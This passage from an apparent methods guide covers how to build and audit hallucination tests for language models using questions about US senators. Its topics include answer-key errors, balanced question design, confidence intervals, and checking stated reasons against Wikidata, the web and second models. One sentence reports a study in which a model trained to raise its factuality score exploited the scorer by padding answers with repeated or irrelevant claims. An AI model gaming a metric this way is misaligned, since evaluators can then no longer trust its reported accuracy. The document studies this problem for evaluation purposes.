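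Matching a name to a person is easier for officeholders, because the office, state and dates rule out most people with the same name. "Senator Stone" could be David Stone of North Carolina or Richard Stone, who represented Florida from 1975 to 1980. It could also be one of many state senators, including several in Mississippi. An ID from the Biographical Directory removes the ambiguity.

Checking where an officeholder studied is harder when the college has changed its name. David Stone graduated from the College of New Jersey, which became Princeton University in 1896. A search for "Princeton" may miss him if the record has only the old name. A search for the old name can also mislead, because Trenton State College renamed itself The College of New Jersey in 1996. A program that matches names alone could link Stone to that college, which didn't exist in his lifetime.

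The question also has to define what counts as having studied somewhere. Voteview's *MACON, Nathaniel (1757-1837)* lists Nathaniel Macon, another North Carolina senator, as having "attended" the College of New Jersey. According to NCpedia, an online encyclopedia of the state, he was enrolled there when the American Revolution began, but some alumni lists give him a degree. He did attend, then, but it is uncertain whether he graduated.

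Wikidata's "educated at" property covers both attending a university and graduating from it, and editors can add the degree as a qualifier. The senator questions ask about a senator's "alma mater", while Zhang and colleagues describe a wrong answer as a false claim that the senator "attended" the university. "Attended" is safer for a test because attendance records are less often disputed. Teaching at a university shouldn't count, although Hiram Bingham III of Connecticut appears among Princeton's senators because he taught there.

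Some cases have no clear yes or no because the person held the office only in part. Alexander Martin was acting governor of North Carolina in 1781 and 1782 before becoming governor in his own right, so whether he was "governor" in January 1782 depends on whether acting service counts. The state legislature chose Francis Locke Jr. to replace Stone in the U.S. Senate in December 1814. Locke resigned a year later without qualifying for the seat, but some records give him a term as senator. A tester should write a rule for such cases before looking at any model's answers, or leave them out.

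### Errors in the records

Anyone can edit Wikidata, so a page may contain recent vandalism or may not have been updated since the last election. The tester should save each result with its date and check the page's edit history when a result is surprising. For members of Congress, a program can also compare the dates in Wikidata with those in the congress-legislators files and flag any that differ.

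Websites that agree may share a single source. Infoplease reproduces Stone's entry from the Biographical Directory, and the National Governors Association cites the same directory on its page about him. If the directory were wrong about Stone, both would probably repeat the mistake.

Automatic rules can catch some bad entries. Suchanek describes YAGO, a database built from Wikidata that enforces rules such as "no person is also a place." That rule would catch a senator entered as a town, but not one entered under the wrong university.

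A tester can estimate how many errors remain by comparing a random sample of entries with the original records. If a sample of n entries contains no errors, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, or about 1% for a sample of 300.

Errors in the answer key distort a model's score. If a model is wrong on a share e of yes-or-no questions and the key is wrong on a share k, independently, the measured error rate is

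e(1 − k) + (1 − e)k

If a model is wrong 5% of the time and the answer key is independently wrong 2% of the time, the model will appear to be wrong 6.8% of the time. As the model improves, mistakes in the key account for a larger share of its apparent errors.

Such mistakes are common in test data. Suchanek reports that 96% of 29 datasets about climate change had mistaken or ambiguous labels, and he asks what a precision of 99% means when only 80% of the dataset is correct. On yes-or-no questions, a model that agreed with 99% of an answer key that was 80% correct would be right between 79% and 81% of the time. Those datasets consist of labelled texts, so the 96% figure is weak evidence about registers of officeholders. It is still a reason to audit any key that people compiled by hand, including the one for the senators.

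### Was the senator answer key right?

One question in the harder version of the senator test asked which of three states, North Carolina, Minnesota or Florida, had ever had a senator who went to Princeton University. Zhang and colleagues write that they made sure none of the states in a question had such a senator. But David Stone, who graduated from Princeton in 1788, represented North Carolina in the Senate, so the right answer is North Carolina.

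Benjamin Hawkins, Alexander Martin, Nathaniel Macon and James Iredell also studied at the college and became senators for North Carolina. No senator from Minnesota or Florida appears to have studied there. A model that answered "North Carolina" and named David Stone would have hallucinated, according to the researchers' key.

The college's old name is the most likely reason the check missed all five North Carolina senators, though the researchers don't describe the check in enough detail to confirm this. All five studied there before 1896, when the College of New Jersey was renamed Princeton University, so a search that didn't connect the two names could miss them all. If a database instead had an independent 80% chance of showing each senator, it would miss all five only about 0.03% of the time.

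The same mistake would affect other states. Senators who studied at Princeton have represented 26 states, and in 13 of those states, every such senator studied there before the name changed. If the check missed these 13 states, 37 states would appear to have had no Princeton senator. Three states drawn at random from the 37 would include at least one of the 13 about 74% of the time, so most of the Princeton questions would have a wrong answer key.

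Even so, the main finding from the harder test would hold. If the researchers drew equally from twelve universities and Princeton was one of them, about 42 of the 500 questions were about Princeton. If the answer key was wrong for all 42, and GPT-4 answered them all correctly but was marked wrong, it would still have got 259 of the other 458 questions wrong, or 57%, compared with the published 60%.

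The main set of 500 questions, each about a single state, is harder to judge, because the printed list of universities is incomplete and the full list may or may not include Princeton. Some universities on the printed list have also changed their names. An audit could start with Duke, which was Trinity College until 1924, and Brown, which was the College of Rhode Island until 1804.

Mistakes in this answer key would affect some models' error rates more than others. Suppose 50 of the 500 answers in the key should have been yes, and both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 said yes to all 50. Without those questions, GPT-4's error rate in 2023 would be 385 out of 450, or 86%, almost the same as the published 87%. GPT-3.5's would fall from 31% to 23%.

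Any mistakes in this key carry over to the projects that reuse it. Ravichander and colleagues also count every yes as a hallucination, though they acknowledge that sources can conflict and that others might choose a different source of truth. garak's detector would likewise count a correct yes as a failure.

An answer key like this can also go out of date. If a question asks whether a state has ever had a senator who attended a certain university, a correct yes stays correct, but a no can become wrong when a new senator takes office. Angela Alsobrooks, who studied at Duke, became a senator for Maryland in January 2025, so the answer for Maryland and Duke is now yes, whatever it was in 2023. Anyone who reuses the questions should check the answers again and publish the date of the check.

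### Building a balanced test

A better test would have equal numbers of yes and no answers for each university. If most of the yes questions were about Harvard and most of the no questions about Caltech, a model could do well by guessing from the name of the university. Princeton suits this kind of test unusually well, because 26 states have had a senator who studied there and 24 apparently haven't. A tester could use all 24 states without a Princeton senator and choose 24 of the other 26 at random. For universities that few senators attended, the number of yes questions would limit the size of the test.

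Questions about dates are easier to balance, and the records behind them are more complete. The tester can ask one yes question and one no question about each senator. For David Stone, the tester could ask whether he was a senator on 1 July 1805 (yes) and on 1 July 1810 (no). Both questions are about the same person, so differences in how well known the senators are can't explain a difference in the results. The hardest no questions are about dates that fall between a senator's terms, as with Stone and Hale.

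The answer key should include the evidence for each answer. For a yes, this is the senator's name, ID and source. For a no about education, it is the list of senators checked and a biography for each. A second person should then work out a sample of the answers without seeing the first person's results. Pairs that remain unknown must be removed, which makes the test slightly easier than real use because it leaves out the least documented people.

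The tester then calculates two error rates: the share of no questions to which the model says yes, and the share of yes questions to which it says no. Each needs an interval to show how far chance could have moved it. The Wilson interval works well even when a model makes very few errors. For an error rate p on n questions, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

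The counts below are made up, for a test with 250 questions of each kind.

| Right answer | Model said yes | Model said no | Model said "unknown" | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 60 | 170 | 20 | 24% | 19.1% to 29.7% |
| Yes | 200 | 25 | 25 | 10% | 6.9% to 14.3% |

The intervals don't overlap, so this model does say yes too readily. A single accuracy figure of 74% would not have shown this. For the original experiment, the formula gives an interval of 83.8% to 89.7% for GPT-4's error rate on the senator questions in 2023. In the step-by-step version, GPT-4 made no errors in 500 questions, which gives an interval of 0% to 0.8%. Neither interval accounts for mistakes in the answer key.

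The table counts "unknown" replies separately because a model that always abstained would have no errors of either kind.

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Twenty questions about Duke aren't fully independent, because a model that associates Duke with politicians may get many of them wrong together. The interval is then too narrow. To allow for this, the tester can repeatedly draw whole universities at random, with replacement, and recalculate the error rates each time. The result will be rough with only twelve universities, so it is better to test 40 universities with a few questions each than twelve with many.

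## How can the stated reasons be checked?

A tester can check a justification by splitting it into single claims and comparing each one with a source. Databases work well for claims about offices and dates, and web searches cover more kinds of claim. Asking the same model again is the simplest check, but it can't catch a falsehood the model has learned. Even if every claim is true, the justification may not support the answer.

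### Splitting an answer into claims

The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes the usual procedure as splitting the text, verifying each fact and combining the results. For officeholders, matching each claim to the right person deserves its own step:

1. Split the justification into claims that each state one fact.
2. Identify the person in each claim, preferably by an ID number.
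3. Turn each claim into a database query, or into a question if no database covers it.
4. Label the claim supported, contradicted or not found.

Much of the older software for checking facts against databases can't handle a chatbot's answer. According to *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (2025), such software is often designed for cases where someone has already isolated a single fact and matched the names in it to database entries.

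Each claim should make sense by itself, so "he resigned in 1807" becomes "David Stone resigned from the US Senate in 1807". In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had a model extract up to ten claims from each article, and required each claim to name its subject and contain no opinions. Splitting text into claims can introduce errors. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to split Wikipedia articles about people, and warns that some of the resulting claims may misrepresent the original. For example, a model might turn "acting governor" into "governor", which could change the claim's label.

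The evidence should also be independent of the answer. Saeed and Razniewski searched only for the subject's name, so the article's wording couldn't influence which pages they found.

A record contradicts a claim only if the two can't both be true. A person has one date of birth, so a different date in a reliable record contradicts the claimed date. In open-world data such as Wikidata, a record that someone attended one university doesn't rule out a second.

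Suppose a user asks a model whether David Stone was a US senator on 1 July 1810, and the model correctly answers no and gives five reasons.

| Claim | Where to look | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Stone was a senator for North Carolina from 1801 to 1807. | List of Senate terms | Supported |
| He returned to the Senate in 1811. | List of Senate terms | Contradicted (it was 1813) |
| He was governor of North Carolina in July 1810. | List of governors | Supported |
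| He graduated from Princeton in 1788. | Biographical Directory | Supported |
| He left the Senate in 1807 because he disliked Washington. | No register of motives | Not found |

### Scoring the verdict and the reasons

With s supported claims, c contradicted and u not found, Saeed and Razniewski calculate two main scores:

precision = s / (s + c)

true rate = s / (s + c + u)

The next table shows scores for the Stone answer and for GPT-4's real answer about New Hampshire and the University of Pennsylvania. GPT-4 made five claims about John P. Hale: he represented New Hampshire, he served two separate periods in the Senate (counted as two claims), he graduated from Bowdoin, and he attended law school at Pennsylvania. The scores assume that the tester's records confirm the first four claims but don't cover where he studied law.

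| Answer | Verdict | Supported | Contradicted | Not found | Precision | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone (made up) | Right | 3 | 1 | 1 | 75% | 60% |
| Hale (GPT-4) | Wrong | 4 | 0 | 1 | 100% | 80% |

The wrong answer's reasons get the better scores. Its "yes" depends on two claims, that Hale represented New Hampshire and that he studied at Pennsylvania, but the records don't cover the second. A tester should therefore also mark which claims the verdict depends on, and count the verdict as justified only if the records support all of them.

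Counting every true claim equally also makes it easy for models to raise their scores. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found that a common scoring method gave credit for repeated and irrelevant claims, and that a model trained to increase its factuality score had learned to exploit this. Similarly, a model could raise its score on questions about senators by adding the senator's birthplace to every answer.

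How the checker treats claims it can't settle matters just as much. Saeed and Razniewski had gpt-5-mini write encyclopedia articles from memory. For subjects with a Wikipedia article, the evidence supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2% and didn't settle 30.5%. These averages give a precision of about 98% if the unsettled claims are left out, but only 68.4% if they are counted as errors.

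The project's *LLMPEDIA* (2026) website covers 20,092 checked claims. As the articles moved to subjects further from the starting point, the share of claims labelled true fell from 94% to 56%, but the share labelled false stayed below 2%. The project concludes that the model wasn't making more false claims about these subjects. The figures can't establish that, because a checker can label a claim false only if it finds evidence against it. An invented degree for a small-town mayor would usually be labelled "not found", along with true claims that nobody had recorded.

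### Asking the same model again

In the senator experiment, models often rejected their own false claims in a new session, though GPT-4 repeated its claim that Willis Smith went to Dartmouth. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) automated this kind of check in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*. The model drafts an answer, writes questions to test its claims, answers them and revises the draft.

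In one example, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York and correctly described her as a former secretary of state. When asked separately where she was born, it answered Chicago, and the revised list left her out.

The main test with officeholders in "Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models" used 56 questions such as "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?", some of them about other professions. The answers were checked against Wikidata. Only about 17% of the names that Llama 65B listed were correct, but when it was asked separate questions about those names, it answered about 70% of them correctly.

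| Method | Right names per answer | Wrong names per answer | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft only | 0.59 | 2.95 | 17% |
| Checks written with the draft in view | 0.41 | 0.98 | 29% |
| Checks answered together, without the draft | 0.38 | 0.68 | 36% |
| Each check answered separately | 0.38 | 0.79 | 32% |

The procedure removed most of the wrong names, but also about a third of the right ones. It worked better when the model couldn't see its draft while answering the checking questions, which fits the evidence that a model tends to stay consistent with what it has already written.

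The wording of the checks may matter too. On a harder set of 55 lists, with the model answering each check separately, 22% of the names were right when the checks were open questions and 19% when they were yes-or-no questions. The difference is small, but Dhuliawala and colleagues also saw ChatGPT agree with claims in yes-or-no questions whether they were right or wrong. "Where did John P. Hale study law?" is therefore a better check than "Did John P. Hale study law at Pennsylvania?"

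A later version in *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) asks each question five times and keeps the most common answer, and the model then writes its final response from the claims that passed. Voting reduces random errors, but it makes the result worse when the model is usually wrong about a question. If a model answers a yes-or-no check correctly 70% of the time, a majority of five answers will be right about 84% of the time. If it is right only 30% of the time, the majority will be right about 16% of the time.

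Further training may even create such beliefs. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) reports that models can memorise false claims they generated themselves. A fresh session wouldn't help in that case, because the model would have learned the claim.

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can also use it to check the stated reasons. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) compared 18 ways of judging single claims without outside evidence. Methods based on internal activity consistently did better than those based on output probabilities, which are a weak signal for claims that follow an earlier error. Most users of commercial chatbots can't see the internal activity or the output probabilities.

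### Asking a second model

A second model helps only when its mistakes differ from those of the first. Suppose each model judges a share e of yes-or-no claims wrongly, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The share that both get wrong is

e² + ρe(1 − e)

If two models are each wrong on 10% of claims and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on 1% of claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, that share rises to 5.5%. Models learn from many of the same web pages, so two of them could easily make the same mistake about politicians who share a name.

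A second model working from memory may also know too little. *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports the accuracy of several models without evidence on AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims. GPT-4o got 53.2% right and the much smaller Qwen3-4B got 52.0%. The *ClaimCheck* system, which uses Qwen3-4B with live web search, reached 76.4%.

Models are more useful for comparing a claim with evidence that someone else supplies. Saeed and Razniewski used GPT-4.1-nano for this. A person then reviewed 99 of its labels on claims checked against Wikipedia, 33 for each of the three labels. The person found only 24 contradicted claims among the 99, so at least nine of the 33 "contradicted" labels were wrong. The other two labels were more reliable.

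A tester can measure how often a checker accepts false claims by giving it claims known to be false. *Beyond Questions* (2026) took 3,065 facts from Wikipedia and replaced the value in each with one from another subject. Its checker accepted 2.2% of the altered facts. For officeholders, a tester could swap the universities of two senators, after confirming that neither attended the other's.

The instructions for a model that checks answers shouldn't assume that an answer contains errors. One test in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* used a prompt that told a model to list three false facts from another model's reasoning, with no option to list fewer. A model given that prompt might have to invent errors in an accurate answer, so the facts it lists need checking too.

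### Searching the web

Web search covers many claims that an encyclopedia leaves out. When *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* checked the same biographies against both, Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that web search supported. Web search also supported nearly every claim that Wikipedia did. Two methods for making models more factual scored below the original model when checked against web evidence, but above it when checked against Wikipedia.

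The benefit also depends on how well a model searches. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models to rate claims checked by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site. The models used PolitiFact's six-point scale, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", and could also answer that they didn't have enough information. The main comparison covers 6,137 claims.

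The researchers scored the models by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each of the six ratings equal weight. Without sources, the standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Reasoning made little difference, and where it helped, the average gain was 0.06. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's by 0.35, but Google's Gemini models did worse with search and rarely cited a page.

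Giving the models summaries of PolitiFact articles improved their scores the most. For each claim, software picked the most similar summaries from a collection of about 24,000. Scores rose by 233% on average, and GPT-4o reached 0.90 with nine summaries. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that a lack of the right information, rather than poor reasoning, holds the models back.

That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. Every summary included PolitiFact's rating, and the article about the claim was among the first six results 98% of the time, so the models mostly had to recognise the matching summary and copy its rating. This is good evidence that they can use a published fact-check, but weak evidence that they can judge a claim nobody has checked. Fact-checkers will almost never have covered an invented degree for a state legislator, so the model would need the legislator's biography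 and would have to draw its own conclusion.

### Checking against a database

Garrido-Merchán and Puente (2025), in *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence*, tried to check facts against Wikidata automatically. They had GPT-4.1 generate facts about William Shakespeare, Jane Austen, Karl Marx and World War II, then ran 76 of them through their software.

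| Result | Facts |
|---|---|
| Matched Wikidata | 36 (47.4%) |
| Labelled contradicted | 26 (34.2%) |
| Not found | 13 (17.1%) |
| No suitable query | 1 (1.3%) |

The researchers read the 26 "contradicted" facts and found that the software had looked up the wrong item for 24. For example, it had matched *Hamlet* to the 1948 film and so rejected Shakespeare as the author. Counting those 24 as right gives the model an accuracy of 96.8%, but this leaves out the 14 facts that the software couldn't check. None of the nine claims about who had influenced whom matched, because Wikidata records few such links.

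For an officeholder without an official ID, a program should treat "contradicted" as a reason to look again.

The record can also be wrong or out of date. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) checked test questions drawn from the more obscure parts of Wikidata and found outdated answers to about 75% of the questions on company headquarters. Some fields held the wrong kind of fact, such as the foundry that cast a sculpture instead of the sculptor. That figure doesn't apply to Senate terms, which rarely change once they have ended, but the record for a local office that changed hands last month could also be outdated.

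Some software checks the query instead of the answer, using rules about which kinds of things can go together. A rule might reject a query for a city's birth date. *What Does an Ontology Catch?* (Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek, 2026) shows how a wrong query can pass. Asked who founded Dublin, a model might write a query for people born in Dublin. Cities can be birthplaces, so the query breaks no rule. A query for senators born in New Hampshire would likewise pass, even if the question was about senators who represented the state.

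Orzechowski and colleagues tested such rules mainly on UniProt, a database of proteins. Real answers flagged by the rules that UniProt's own experts wrote were only slightly more likely to be wrong than answers picked at random. False alarms can also do harm, since a model may respond by changing a correct answer.

### Claims with no record

A tester can't use a database to confirm that Stone left the Senate because he disliked Washington. A letter in which he gave that reason would be evidence of what he said, but he might have had other reasons. The tester should label a motive "not found" unless a source supports it, and record it separately from his resignation.

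A reader can check a quotation by searching for the exact words and then looking at the original speech or letter. Finding the words on several quotation websites isn't enough, because those sites copy from one another. Some events are easier to check than others. Legislatures publish many of their votes, but no register lists every meeting or accusation.

### Looking up the record first

Checking an answer after the model gives it can remove a false reason but leave the wrong verdict in place. If a program deletes the Pennsylvania claim from GPT-4's answer about Hale, a wrong "yes" remains, followed by four true statements. The program therefore has to work out the verdict again from the remaining claims. Looking up the record first avoids this problem because the model can base its verdict on the record.

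To check a stated reason against Wikidata, a model has to write a correct query. *GRASP* (Walter and Bast, 2025) gives the example of asking who was governor of Ohio at the end of 2011. The model has to compare dates and find the separate item for "governor of Ohio". Without help, it will almost certainly invent the item's identifier.

Walter and Bast gave models functions to search for items and properties, run queries and look at the results. GPT-4.1 scored 72.5 out of 100 on one set of Wikidata questions. On a harder set based on requests from real Wikidata users, it scored 42.6 with an extra round of feedback. Qwen2.5 72B's score on the first set fell from 61.7 to 43.8 when it could only run queries. Even with the search functions, the models sometimes invented properties instead of searching for them.

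Chenene, Rosas-Hinostroza and colleagues (2026), in *Wikidata Search Traces*, tested newer models on a copy of Wikidata from February 2026. Half of their 100 questions named the person or thing they were about, while the rest described it through a chain of clues, such as a race held at a certain type of circuit. The models either called the search functions one at a time or wrote Python code that could make many calls and store the results.

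| Model | Method | Named subject, out of 50 | Chain of clues, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Code | 46 | 28 |
| gpt-6-luna | Code | 42 | 19 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Single calls | 40 | 20 |
| gpt-6-luna | Single calls | 40 | 9 |
| GLM-5.3-flash | Single calls | 37 | 13 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Single calls | 31 | 10 |

Writing code helped the two models that tried it, mainly by getting them further along the chain. Even after reaching the right item, Qwen3.8-27B answered correctly only about three quarters of the time and gpt-6-luna about half. The figures are rough because there were only 50 questions of each kind. A score of 46 out of 50, for example, has a 95% interval of about 81% to 97%. All the models ran at low reasoning effort, so these results may understate what they can do.

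A question about when David Stone served is like the questions with a named subject, where the best result was 92%. The question about New Hampshire and Pennsylvania names no senator, so it is closer to the harder kind. Its correct result is also an empty list, which neither study tested. Walter and Bast left out questions with no answer, and Chenene and colleagues told the models that every question had an answer. A model accustomed to that instruction might keep searching until it found a senator who seemed to fit.

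Developers no longer have to build such tools themselves, because Wikimedia's *Wikidata MCP* connects language models to Wikidata's search and query services. One of its aims, according to a presentation at WikidataCon (2025), is to have models invent fewer identifiers.

A model may not use the record even after it has been looked up, as Copilot's answer about the pope showed. A model that has found Stone's terms can also add a motive from memory. The safest procedure is to look up the record, have the model base its verdict on it, then check any claim in the answer that the record doesn't contain. For the question about Stone in 1810, one query would settle the verdict and both Senate dates, leaving his governorship, degree and reason for resigning to check afterwards.
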